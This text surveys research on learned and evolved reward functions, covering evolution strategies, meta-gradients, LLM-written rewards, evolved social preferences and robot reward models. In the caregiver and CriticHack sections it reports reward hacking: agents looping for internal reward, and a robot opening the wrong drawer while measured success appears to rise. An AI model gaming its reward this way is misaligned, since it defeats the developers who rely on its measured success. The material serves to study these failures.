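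Every method alternates between an inner loop, which trains new agents on candidate reward functions, and an outer loop, which scores the agents' fitness and adjusts the candidates.

Fitness can measure the agent's behaviour over its whole history, as in Zheng and colleagues' work, or only after training. The choice matters for transfer because only scoring the whole history selects for rewards that shorten the period of bad behaviour while an agent learns.

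### Evolution strategies

One way to adjust a reward is the kind of evolution that Sapora and colleagues used for their shaping term. Let φ be the reward's parameters. An evolution strategy draws n random vectors ε₁ to εₙ from a standard normal distribution, trains an agent with each set of parameters φ + σεᵢ, and records its fitness Fᵢ. The estimated gradient, the direction in which fitness rises fastest, is

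g = (1 / nσ) × Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

and φ takes a small step in that direction. Testing each variation together with its opposite makes the estimate more reliable. Suppose a reward has a single weight, now at 1, with σ = 0.1 and a draw of ε = 1.5. An agent trained with a weight of 1.15 scores 62, and one trained with 0.85 scores 56. This pair gives an estimate of (62 − 56) / (2 × 0.1) × 1.5 = 45, so the weight should go up.

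The method only needs a score from the learner, so it works with any learning algorithm. Some versions, such as the popular CMA-ES, get slow when there are many parameters. CMA-ES also learns which parameters should vary together, and its computing time grows with the square of the number of parameters. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) used CMA-ES to evolve policies in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, and had to replace a network of 244,288 parameters with one of 23,616.

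### Meta-gradients

Zheng and colleagues calculate the direction instead of sampling it, using the fact that an agent's updates depend smoothly on its reward. Suppose that raising the learned reward for some action by 1 would move one of the policy's parameters up by 0.05 at the next update, and that moving this parameter up by 1 would raise the true return by 2. Raising the learned reward by 1 then raises the true return by about 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. This is the chain rule from calculus. With η for the reward's parameters and θ for the policy's, the general form is

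meta-gradient = E[ G × ∇θ log π(a|s) × ∇η θ ]

G is the true return over the rest of the agent's lifetime. The middle term is the change in θ that makes the chosen action more likely, and the last term is how much θ would differ now if the reward had been slightly different during earlier updates.

The outer loop can therefore adjust the reward many times within a lifetime, rather than only once at the end, but this works only if the learner's updates are differentiable.

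### Language models that write reward code

A language model can adjust a reward function that is written as a computer program. In *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote Python reward functions for a simulated car, a humanoid robot that runs and a robot hand that opens a door. Each function is a sum of terms, such as one for smooth driving.

Each of the 16 reward functions in a generation trains one agent. Ten people then each watch 20 pairs of short video clips, choose the better clip in each pair, and tick boxes for what they liked or disliked. The researchers convert these choices into fitness scores with the Elo system, which rates chess players by whom they beat.

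To create the next generation, GPT-4 either rewrites one component of a successful reward using the judges' comments or combines the best components of two rewards. A new reward survives if its fitness is at least the average of its group. The 13 groups evolve separately, with occasional exchanges, so that the search doesn't settle on one design too early.

After seven generations, new judges rated the car's driving 1575, compared with 1586 for a human driver and 1397 for an agent trained on an expert-designed reward. On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer the agent trained on the evolved reward to the one trained on the experts' reward about 74% of the time. Eureka, an earlier system that keeps only the best reward from each round, reached 1499 with the same kind of human feedback.

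Hazra and colleagues also trained new agents from scratch on the best driving reward in two altered environments. With a new landscape and marked lanes, these agents lasted 1,146 of 1,500 steps on average, compared with 710 for agents trained on the experts' reward. In heavier traffic they lasted only 135 of 1,000 steps, compared with 71. A human driver completed both drives. The researchers suspect the shortfall came from the agents' vision, which sometimes missed oncoming cars, rather than from the reward. They didn't test a transferred policy. For real cars, though, they suggest transferring the policy trained in simulation, so even then the evolved reward would be used only in simulation.

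### Every candidate needs a training run

Sapora and colleagues used 19,200 inner runs to search for a shaping term. Hazra and colleagues needed about 50 hours on 16 GPUs to train 16 agents for the driving task, or about 50 GPU-hours per agent. At that rate, 19,200 runs would take the same 16 GPUs almost seven years, with only one run in one environment for each candidate. Testing each candidate in ten environments, with three random seeds in each, would take 576,000 runs.

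Researchers therefore have to choose between many short runs and a few long ones. The published settings imply roughly these totals:

| Search | Agents trained | Steps per agent | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, room with three objects | At least 512,000 | Up to 500 | 256 million |
| Hazra and colleagues, car | 112 | 500,000 | 56 million |
| Hazra and colleagues, each robot task | 112 | 5 million | 560 million |

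112 candidates are enough for GPT-4 because it has already learned a good deal about what people want from a driver. This prior learning probably helps least with goals that people have written little about or described badly.

### Noisy fitness

Two agents trained on the same reward can end up with quite different scores. In the example with the single weight, suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10. The gap between 62 and 56 then means very little, because the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 14. Reducing that to 2 would take 50 runs at each weight. An evolution strategy can work even if some pairs are wrong, because errors partly cancel over many pairs, but more noise still means more runs. To reduce the noise, Zheng and colleagues average over 64 lifetimes, each with its own task and starting weights, before every change to the reward.

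Hazra and colleagues could do only one run per reward, so a good reward could lose because of one unlucky run. The judging adds more noise. With 200 pairs per generation, each agent appears in about 25 comparisons if it competes only within its generation, and chance shifts its share of wins by about 10 percentage points. Picking a winner makes this worse, because among 16 equally good rewards, the highest score will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the true value. Using new judges for the final comparison removed some of that upward bias. But the researchers ran the whole search with only two random seeds, which is too few to know how reliably it finds a good reward.

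### Meta-gradients cut short

An exact meta-gradient would have to follow the reward's influence through every update in a lifetime, and there can be thousands. Zheng and colleagues stop after five. Five updates cover 20 steps of a lifetime of up to 500 in the room with three objects, and 80 steps of up to 500,000 in the task with a key and boxes. Stopping this early would make a reward look bad if it slowed learning at first but helped much later.

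To compensate, they train another network to estimate how much true reward the agent will collect in the rest of its lifetime, and they found these estimates crucial. Scoring learned rewards by lifetime return also worked better than scoring them by single episodes in three of their four tasks. An agent sometimes has to spend an episode trying an object that turns out to be bad, and scoring that episode alone would discourage it from trying the object.

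This only partly fixes the problem. The estimating network's input is the agent's history, so its estimate can't reflect a change in the policy that hasn't yet affected behaviour. The horizon is also shorter than the word "lifetime" suggests. With the outer loop's discount of 0.99 per step, a true reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. Evolution strategies can score complete lifetimes without an estimating network or discounting, but they have to run each lifetime in full.

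### Rewards that suit one learner or a short life

A search finds rewards that work for the learners it tested, which may differ from the agent a developer later wants to train. Zheng and colleagues' successful test with Q-learning is encouraging, but both their algorithms learned in the same small room.

The length of training can matter more than the algorithm. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, simulated a population of about 130 to 150 agents that gain energy by eating and lose it by moving or just staying alive. At every step, agents with little energy are more likely to die, and agents with plenty are more likely to have a child. The child starts with a random policy and inherits its parent's reward function, with small random changes:

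reward = w₁ × food eaten + 0.01 × w₂ × strength of movement

Both weights started near zero and could range from −10 to 10. After ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was almost always positive in all five runs, and mostly above 4. The movement weight was slightly negative in three runs, which trains agents to save energy, and strongly positive in the other two, which trains them to waste it.

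Kanagawa and Doya guess that a reward for moving helps newborn agents explore before they have eaten anything, but may hinder them once they can forage. This is plausible because the average agent lived for 6,310 steps and updated its policy every 1,024, so it had only about six updates in its life. Selection in this world therefore mostly favoured rewards that help beginners. A single agent trained on such a reward for millions of steps might move too much and neglect its food. The researchers suggest letting the reward change between childhood and adulthood.

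The evolved reward also depended on the environment. When the food supply kept moving from corner to corner, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs, even though finding food was about as hard as before.

Learned rewards can also reflect accidental regularities in their training tasks. In another of Zheng and colleagues' tasks, the values of two objects swapped every 250 episodes. The learned reward began to penalise the agent's usual choice a few episodes before each swap, which helped the agent adjust faster. If the swaps came every 400 episodes in a new environment, the penalties would presumably come at the wrong time. The reward learned for finding the hidden goal has a similar weakness, because it discourages exploration after the agent finds one goal, and no training task had a second.

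### Rewards that selection barely affects

In some worlds, Kanagawa and Doya added a second food that was either poor, giving a fifth of the normal energy, or poisonous, costing energy (the study gives both 0.4 and 0.6 units). The weight for normal food still became strongly positive in every run. The weight for poor food ended up anywhere from negative to positive, although eating it always gave some energy. The weight for poison was positive in most runs, so agents were learning to eat something that harmed them.

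The researchers suspect that a negative weight for poor food helps agents concentrate on better food. That can't explain the positive weight for poison, but chance might. The random changes at birth come from a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 0.02, which produces occasional large jumps. Over 300 generations, the changes add up to a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 6. Without selection, the weight in about half of all family lines would therefore end up more than 6 away from where it started, ignoring the limits at −10 and 10.

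Weak selection doesn't always cause drift. In a smaller world with the same food supply, food was easy to find, agents lived 19 times as long, and the weights hardly changed. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to weak selection, but the low number of births probably matters too, because the weights change only at birth.

Rare disasters could pose the same problem as minor foods. Suppose a disaster strikes in one lifetime out of 1,000 and reduces the agent's fitness to zero. A reward function that does nothing to prevent it loses only 0.1% of its average fitness. In a population of 140, chance can easily outweigh fitness differences much below 1/140, or about 0.7%. Developers could make the disaster more common in the simulation or give it more weight in the fitness function, but only if they anticipated it.

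### Writing the fitness function

Hazra and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem with automatic fitness functions. They say that someone who could design a good measure of fitness for driving could arguably design a good reward just as easily.

As a general claim this goes too far. A reward has to guide an agent step by step, while a fitness measure only has to score the result. The true reward for opening boxes was easy to write, but agents trained on it alone never opened one, and a search solved that problem. A search can't correct a mistaken measure of success, though, and their own hand-written measure for driving may be mistaken. In heavy traffic, it gave 0.68 to agents that lasted 135 steps and 0.75 to the human who drove all 1,000. In a search guided by that measure, finding a reward that gets the car to the end of the drive would improve the score only slightly.

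Their solution is to use people as the fitness function, because people can recognise good driving without being able to define it. Agents did better with human feedback than with automatic feedback. But the judges see only about 15 minutes of each car's driving, in 25 clips of about 35 seconds, so they would see a dangerous mistake that happens once an hour in only about one car in five. And human feedback doesn't solve the regress for behaviour that people can't assess from a video, such as whether an answer is honest.

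Survival is another possible substitute, since nobody has to define success if unsuccessful agents die out. But the designer still decides what it takes to survive. When Kanagawa and Doya doubled the energy used by movement, the population died out in all ten trial runs, so they chose milder settings. More importantly, selection for survival favours rewards that help agents survive in that particular world, so it leads to safe behaviour only if behaving safely helps them survive there.

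### Rewards that change from mother to child

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) doubts that anyone could find a unique measure of success for an animal in an ecosystem, and uses survival instead. His simulated creatures eat, mate and collect objects. They get separate rewards for these activities and a fixed penalty for pain. He chose the starting weights of the rewards by trial and error.

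The weights change at each birth, when the algorithm compares the reward the mother has collected from each source with the amount expected at her age. If she has collected more, her child inherits a slightly higher weight for that source, and if less, a slightly lower one. Children are therefore rewarded somewhat more for living as their mothers did, and mothers who live badly tend to have fewer children. All the creatures share one policy, which learns continuously from everyone's rewards, so each creature's weights contribute to how all of them behave.

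Bailey tested this with useless coins that each gave a reward of 0.3. The supply rose from 10 coins every ten seconds to more than 100, until collecting them took up the time needed for eating and mating. All 80 populations with fixed weights died out, but 18 of the 22 with updated weights survived. In the populations with updated weights, the average weight for coins fell to about 0.03 or 0.04.

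In 40 of the 80 populations that died, the creatures had kept learning throughout. Those runs resemble reward transfer, because agents kept training on a frozen reward after their environment had changed. The reward had supported a stable population when coins were scarce but led to collapse when they were plentiful. The reward was not the only cause, since Bailey points out that a policy of collecting fewer coins and living longer would have earned more even under the old weights, but the populations collapsed before they found it.

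Updating can also be too slow. When the objects were strongly poisonous, all 12 populations died. When body traits such as size evolved alongside the weights, 9 of 12 populations survived a slower increase in coins but none survived a faster one. The method can change only the weights of rewards that someone has already included. For alignment, it also gives up much of the appeal of a frozen reward, because developers who approve of today's weights have no assurance about the weights of later generations.

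### Fitness as the reward

Abrantes and colleagues avoid the outer loop by calculating the reward directly from fitness, which they define as the survival and spread of an agent's genes. At each step, an agent's reward is the sum of the fractions of its genes that it shares with each living agent, including itself. An agent with one living child that shares half its genes and one unrelated neighbour gets a reward of 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5. At death, the agent gets a final reward for the copies of its genes that will live on, which the method estimates from the future rewards predicted for its relatives.

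In a grid world where agents can attack each other and take food, agents at first attacked everyone and later learned to spare their relatives. Old agents that could no longer reproduce eventually let younger relatives kill them and take their food. Families trained this way also drove rival families with policies evolved by CMA-ES to extinction. Because the rivals were evolved policies, this result doesn't show whether a search over rewards would have found a better reward to learn from. Abrantes and colleagues say that their reward always agrees with fitness but may not be the best one for a learner, and they used a denser version to speed up some of the training.

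The method works only in a simulation, where a program can count every copy of a gene, and only if the designer wants agents to spread their genes. It does avoid a problem that affects any search for a reward function in a population of learners. As the agents learn, each one changes what counts as fit behaviour for the others, so Abrantes and colleagues expect that evolution would have no fixed reward to converge on. A reward that worked well for an agent with one set of partners may work badly with others.

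## Simulations of learned and evolved rewards for cooperation

Researchers usually study cooperation between learning agents in social dilemmas, where each agent does best for itself by acting selfishly, but all of them end up worse off if they all act selfishly than if they all cooperate. The simplest example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two agents can cooperate, which lowers its own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 3, or defect, which changes neither reward. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each agent therefore gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

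Two grid games, Cleanup and Harvest, spread the same conflict over many steps. In both games, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river, and the dirtier the river, the more slowly apples grow in a distant field. An agent can leave the field to clean the river, but it earns no reward for cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and they never grow back in a patch that agents have stripped bare. Each agent gains by eating quickly, but the group eats more if everyone holds back. An agent can also tag another with a beam, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the tagged agent's by 50.

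### One reward for the whole group

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) evolved rewards for both games. Five agents play together, and each trains on its own game reward plus an extra reward from a small neural network. The network's inputs are the recent rewards of all five agents, with the agent's own always first. Older rewards fade by 2.5% per step, so an apple counts half as much after about 27 steps. The network has only 14 weights, enough to represent a simple social preference, such as a bonus when others are eating.

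Wang and colleagues drew the five players from a population of 50 policies and gave all five the same reward network, drawn from a separate population. They selected policies by each agent's own return from the game, and reward networks by the group's total return.

A made-up example shows why this separation matters. Suppose an agent that cleans the river gives up 10 apples, and its cleaning adds 5 apples to the harvest of each of the five players, including itself. If each agent has its own reward network, a network that trains its agent to clean leaves that agent with 5 fewer apples and gives the other four players 5 more each. Selection by individual return would eliminate that network, although the group gained 15 apples. If all five agents share a network that trains them to clean, each player gains 15 apples. Selection by the group's total return then favours that network by 75 apples.

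The results fit this reasoning. The table gives the total return of the five players.

| Reward network | Choice of partners | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 | 400 |
| One per agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| None | Cooperators play together | No better | No better |
| One per agent | Cooperators play together | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by the group | Random | As high | As high |

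Agents in Harvest get a total of 400 when they all eat as fast as they can. Grouping cooperators together worked only because the researchers could measure cooperation directly, for example by counting the steps each agent had spent cleaning. The shared reward didn't need this information. It also matched a hand-written reward called inequity aversion, which penalises an agent for having more or less than the others.

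Another variant gave the network the rewards that players expected to receive soon instead of those they had recently received. A shared network with these inputs still did better than no network, but its results were generally worse and less stable than with recent rewards, with more tagging in Harvest. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a network is of little use until the agents have learned to predict their rewards well.

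The evolved rewards differed between the two games. In Cleanup, the network evolved a simple rule that rewards an agent when others are being rewarded. In Harvest, it needed two large weights with opposite signs, perhaps to stop others from taking too many apples. The researchers see this difference as a reason to evolve social preferences instead of designing them. It also suggests that the rewards may transfer poorly, because the Cleanup rule could encourage agents in Harvest to stand by while others strip the trees.

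Wang and colleagues don't report testing either reward in the other game or using it to retrain policies. Their policies passed on what they had learned as the rewards evolved, so the final rewards didn't have to train policies from scratch. Each reward network worked with many different policies, which is some evidence that it could work with unfamiliar partners. But those partners all trained on the same reward, so none of them was selfish.

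### After the caregiver leaves

An agent can learn a reward function from someone who rewards good behaviour for a while, instead of getting one through evolution. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated a caregiver who does this and then leaves.

The first task has no partner. In a 5 by 5 grid with three obstacles, the caregiver gives the agent a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square, and each step forward subtracts 0.045. The caregiver leaves after 6,000 episodes. An ordinary agent soon stops going to the square, because moving now only reduces its reward. The alternative agent trains a reward model on the caregiver's past rewards, and the model continues to reward it after the caregiver leaves. This agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

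To test generalisation, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents in grids with one obstacle while the caregiver was present. After the caregiver left, the agents trained in grids with five obstacles, using only the reward model. These agents earned significantly more of the caregiver's reward than the policy they had when the caregiver left. They did not differ significantly from agents that trained on the caregiver's true reward in the new grids, though with ten runs per method the test could have missed a modest difference.

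This is a test outside the training distribution, but the old policy had no further training, while the other agents started from that policy and continued to learn. The experiment therefore shows the value of taking a learned reward along with a policy, but not that the reward alone could have trained a new agent. The goal was also the same green square in both phases.

The reward model needed enough data. When the researchers trained it on a twelfth of the caregiver's rewards, the agents earned more and more internal reward after the caregiver left but reached the square less and less often. Some walked in loops that the model scored highly. This is reward hacking of an internalised value, and monitoring an agent's own reward would not reveal the problem.

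In the prosocial task, the caregiver rewards the agent when a second player reaches the green square. A boulder always blocks that player's way, and only the agent can pick it up and move it. After 2,400 episodes the caregiver left, and agents with a reward model kept helping in newly generated grids, while agents without one stopped.

The second player is a script that walks to the green square if there is a clear path and otherwise stands still. It can't exploit the agent, and its goal never changes. A reward model could therefore score well by detecting a player on a green square, without representing the player's goal. If a new partner's goal were a red square, this reward would train an agent to clear the wrong path. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tested only new grids of the same type, so their results can't distinguish a reward for helping from a reward for getting someone onto a green square.

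They also warn that a real caregiver might praise the agent as soon as it moves the boulder, because the agent's part of the job is then done. An agent that takes this praise literally would learn to value moving boulders.

### Rewards for helping relatives

A prosocial reward can also count benefits to relatives, an idea taken from biology. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each agent a short string of artificial genes. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus h times its partner's payoff, where h is the fraction of genes they share. This resembles the reward that Abrantes and colleagues calculated from shared genes, but here the agents play prisoner's dilemmas. The table applies the rule to the game described above for two agents that share three of their four genes.

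| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Agent's reward with h = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 3.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 3 | 2.25 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 1.25 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 |

Cooperating now gives a higher reward whatever the partner does. If cooperating takes c from the agent and gives b to the partner, it changes the agent's reward by hb − c, so it raises the reward when hb is greater than c. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule and use it to predict when helping relatives can spread by natural selection.

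In the first experiment, 64 agents with different genes all played one another. They could recognise each opponent but not see its genes, and they learned a separate response to each. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose relatedness was above the threshold predicted by Hamilton's rule. Without the added term, they all defected.

In the second experiment, agents couldn't tell opponents apart, so they had to treat everyone alike. They lived in eight communities of eight, and the members of each community had identical genes. Cooperation was more common when agents had fewer links to other communities and when the benefit of cooperating was large compared with the cost.

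The second experiment suggests a case where this reward would transfer better than a policy. If links to outsiders are a tenth as likely as links within the community, the average relatedness of an agent's partners is about 0.75, so cooperation is worthwhile when the benefit is more than 1.34 times the cost. If all links are equally likely, average relatedness falls to about 0.49, and the benefit must be more than twice the cost. With a benefit of 1.5 times the cost, a policy of cooperating learned in the first population would be wrong in the second, while an agent retrained there on the same reward would learn to defect.

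But this means the reward has transferred without the cooperation. An agent that shares no genes with its partner has no reason to help it. A developer could make the agent care about everyone equally by assigning everyone the same genes, but then the developer would have decided whom the agent cares about.

Rosseau and colleagues designed their reward by hand, so their experiments don't show whether a learned one would transfer. They tested it only in prisoner's dilemmas, where every agent used the same kind of reward, and left richer environments for future work.

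### Other payoffs and other games

A milder test than a new game is to keep the game and change the size of its payoffs. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, did this with methods in which agents reward or penalise one another. One of them is LIO, short for Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents, in which each agent learns how much reward to give others for their actions. (Researchers sometimes call such payments "reward transfer", as *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) does, but this has nothing to do with moving a reward function to another environment.)

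In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Multiplying every payoff by 10 doesn't change the dilemma, but it can make an incentive of fixed size too small to induce cooperation. In MATE, for example, agents exchange tokens worth a fixed reward. A token has to be worth at least what an agent loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too, which is 1 in the original game and 10 in the scaled one.

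LIO can learn the size of its incentives, but it also failed, producing a lot of cooperation with the original payoffs and much less with the scaled ones. Altmann and colleagues then changed the payoffs gradually or in steps during training, over 20 runs per method. LIO maintained cooperation in a coin-collecting game with four players, but cooperation fell substantially in the two-player version, the prisoner's dilemma and Harvest. LIO could adapt its incentives throughout, so freezing them would probably not have helped.

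The researchers' own method, DRIVE, has agents report their rewards to one another and transfer reward based on the differences. In the prisoner's dilemma, this swaps the payoffs of a lone defector and its victim, so the defector gets −3 and the victim 0. Cooperation is then best at any payoff scale, and agents using DRIVE kept cooperating apart from brief dips when the payoffs came close to zero. But the exchange rule is designed rather than learned, and a false report could penalise an agent that has done nothing wrong. The proof that DRIVE copes with new payoffs assumes that everyone's rewards change in the same way.

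Researchers have tested language models across different games, but they transferred the trained policy rather than the reward function. According to *MoralReason* (2025), Tennant and colleagues trained a language model in 2024 on rewards based on moral theories, and what it learned carried over to similar games. *MoralReason* adds that the games were so alike, and the training so long, that this result is hard to count as proof of generalisation.

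Language models' behaviour in social dilemmas can also depend heavily on the circumstances. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, had an average morality score of 32.8% in games without a moral framing, with a standard deviation of 17.9 points. Scores for most models varied widely with the game, the opponent and whether the model's survival was at risk. Results from a few similar games are therefore weak evidence of how such an agent will behave elsewhere.

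### Working out what benefits someone else

A reward for reaching cell 3 of the corridor needs only the agent's position, whereas a reward for helping needs some way to recognise other agents and to tell what is good for them. How to do either can change from one environment to the next. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their reward network every player's true rewards. But the network has exactly five inputs, so someone would have to decide how to handle a sixth player. Other people's rewards also aren't available as numbers outside a simulator.

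*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removed agents' access to each other's true rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does. It then applies the same predictor to what it sees happening to others, in effect estimating what it would have earned in their place. These estimates replace the others' true rewards in hand-written social preferences such as inequity aversion.

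Agents learned to cooperate this way in Cleanup, a version of Harvest, and Escape Room. In Escape Room with five agents, at least three must pull a lever and lose 1 each, and then each agent at the door receives 10, so the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Ordinary agents never learned to pull the lever, while the best agents with estimated rewards reached the maximum. In Harvest, they got twice the total reward of ordinary agents but less than agents that saw the true rewards.

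Mohamed and colleagues tuned the preferences separately for each game and group size, so these results don't show that one preference works across games. They did reuse the Cleanup settings in one altered version of the game, where two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. For every type of preference, the estimated rewards still led to a more even division than the true rewards did, with a similar total. But no method gave more apples to the agents that valued them more. The estimates work best when all agents value the same things, and the researchers say the method can't handle agents whose rewards come from different events.

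In another failure, agents with inequity aversion in their reward stopped cooperating when they could see only the area around each player. They estimated other players' current rewards as accurately as before. The failure came from the part of the method that estimates a player's future prospects, which had been essential to the agents' success when they could see the whole map.

Learning other agents' interests from their behaviour is also difficult because the same action can reflect an agent's own interests or its attitude towards others. A cook who blocks a colleague's way to the stove might like standing there or might dislike the colleague. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model each agent's reward as its own interests plus λ times the average of the others' interests. A negative λ means that the agent prefers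 the others to do badly. They prove that an observer can't separate the two parts by watching one fixed group, but can by watching each agent in two sufficiently different groups. This is similar to learning a reward from experts in several environments, except that the group varies instead of the environment.

They tested the idea in a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial cooks, two of whom work at a time. Their method used demonstrations to infer what each cook wanted. They then replaced one cook with an AI partner that could give any chosen weight to the other's interests, including weights not shown in any demonstration. The error in the remaining cook's return was 0.025 with demonstrations from all three pairs and 0.33 with the same number from a single pair, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

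When a method confuses interests with altruism, a partner meant to be helpful can become an adversary, because giving more weight to someone's misjudged interests makes things worse for them. The remaining cook in these tests was selfish, so they are the closest thing to a test of an inferred reward with a selfish partner. But the researchers set the degree of altruism themselves, kept the kitchen the same, and measured how well the cook did, not whether the cook took advantage of the AI.

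### Partners who take advantage

Even an agent that knows exactly what benefits its partner may be easy to exploit. Suppose an agent in the first prisoner's dilemma values its partner's payoff as much as its own. If it cooperates with a defector, it gets -1 and the defector gets 3, so its reward is 2, compared with 0 for defecting. Training will therefore teach it to cooperate with the defector every time. Navigation rewards don't have this weakness because a maze doesn't adapt to exploit the agent.

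Something similar happened in Cleanup without any deliberately selfish agents. Mohamed and colleagues gave five agents a benevolent preference, which adds the others' true rewards to each agent's own. This is much like the rule that Wang and colleagues' network evolved for the same game. The group ate 1,530 apples, more than under any other method. But the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned.

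Inequity aversion offers some protection against exploitation, because an agent that dislikes having less than others has a reason to stop serving them. Combined with estimated rewards, it gave each agent about a fifth of the apples and the cleaning, though the total was about 12% lower. But the same preference can cause conflict in another game. In Harvest, inequity aversion based on true rewards led agents to almost stop eating or to fire at one another, and the group's return averaged −1,935.

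Adding selfish partners to the simulations would not solve the problem unless the fitness function also changed. In the made-up Cleanup example, a lone cleaner among four selfish players loses 5 apples while the group gains 15. Selection by the group's total return would still favour a reward that trains the agent to clean for the selfish players.

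## Reward functions used outside the simulator: robots, route planning and language models

Engineers who train a robot in simulation usually transfer the policy. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) note in *RoboReward* that most early work on real-world robot learning did this. Domain randomisation helps the policy work on hardware that differs slightly from the simulator. Transferring a reward function is harder because, outside a simulator, no program can directly read whether a drawer is open, for example. Until recently, someone had to score every attempt by hand or write a separate reward function for each task.

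### Reward models that watch robots

Several groups now train general-purpose reward models for robots. They start with a vision-language model, a network that has learned from images and text, and train it further to score how well videos of robots match written instructions. They then freeze the model and use its scores to train robots on new tasks.

Lee and colleagues' model scores a video of a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Most of their recordings showed successes, so they created artificial failures from them. For example, they could pair a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with the instruction to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Without these artificial failures, their smaller model's average error on unseen instructions rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points. This fits the HalfCheetah experiments, where the reward models were probably trained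 on too little bad running to guide a policy at the start of its training.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. Its model estimates progress at every frame. The model also learns to pick the better of two videos, so failed attempts are useful even if nobody has scored them.

In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how many steps remain until the robot reaches its goal. The reward for each step is the amount by which that prediction falls. A push that lowers it from 20 to 18 gets a reward of 2, while dropping an object might raise it from 5 to 30, for a reward of −25. They show that this is a shaped version of a reward for reaching states from which the human demonstrators would soon have finished. The reward therefore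 contains some information about the demonstrators' policy, and it undervalues states from which the robot could finish quickly only by a method the demonstrators didn't use.

The table gives success rates on real robots. None of the reward models had extra training for these tasks.

| Task | Reward from | Starting policy | After practice on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a banana around a table | Ghasemipour and colleagues | 63% | 85% |
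| Put a toy monkey on a towel | Lee and colleagues | 5% | 50% |
| Open a drawer | Lee and colleagues | 10% | 80% |
| Task with one stage | Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues | 20% | 85% |
| Task with two stages | Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues | 20% | 70% |

In every row, the researchers carried over both a policy and a reward. The banana test is the most informative about new behaviour, because the earlier recordings showed only blocks. At first the robot pushed the banana in places that made it spin. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, it had learned to push the middle or the tips.

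In the other four rows, the old policy contributed more to the results than you would guess from the percentages. Those experiments used DSRL, a method that leaves the old policy unchanged and learns which random noise to feed into it, so practice could only bring out behaviour that the old policy could already produce.

Lee and colleagues also trained policies on scores from a person, which raised success to 75% on the monkey task and 90% on the drawer. Policies trained on the learned reward did nearly as well on the drawer. On the monkey task, they succeeded in 10 of 20 trials, compared with 15 of 20 for those trained on the person's scores, a difference that could be due to chance.

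One of the Robometer experiments comes closer to transferring only the reward. The researchers trained policies from recordings of the SO-101, a robot arm absent from the reward model's training data. Across two tasks, policies trained with Robometer's scores succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative reward. However, the experiment compared only rewards and did not test a policy from another robot.

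These models work better in some settings than in others. Lee and colleagues' larger model had the lowest average error of the 22 models they tested, at 0.67 points, but its error was 1.39 on recordings of one two-armed robot. Video also can't always show whether a robot has reached its goal. In one simulated task, the cameras couldn't show whether the robot had pushed a peg to the end of a socket, so Ghasemipour and colleagues added a small bonus from the simulator for real success. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues warn that their model can't sense contact forces and hasn't learned to recognise safety-critical states.

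Much of the generalisation seems to come from the vision-language model rather than the robot recordings. In simulated block-pushing, Ghasemipour and colleagues compared rewards from two models, one trained on images and text jointly and the other trained on them separately. The jointly trained model's reward led to better policies with 20% of the demonstrations than the other model's did with 80%. *D&A* (2026) uses a general model, Gemini 3 Flash, with no robot-specific training. Its scores gave no reward for handling an ice-cream cone when the task was to handle a banana. With this reward, a real robot reached 100% success in about 90 minutes, while success stayed at 5% with a rival reward that scored successes and failures alike.

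### The wrong drawer

A policy trained on a learned reward can succeed more often and still learn the wrong goal. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Robometer's scores to continue training the policy of a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They then ran the resulting policies on a real robot arm without further training. Each row of the table gives the results of 120 real trials.

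| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on a repaired Robometer reward | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Only the policy ran on the real robot, and it still behaved in the way it had learned from the error in the reward function. Developers who checked only the success rate would have seen an improvement.

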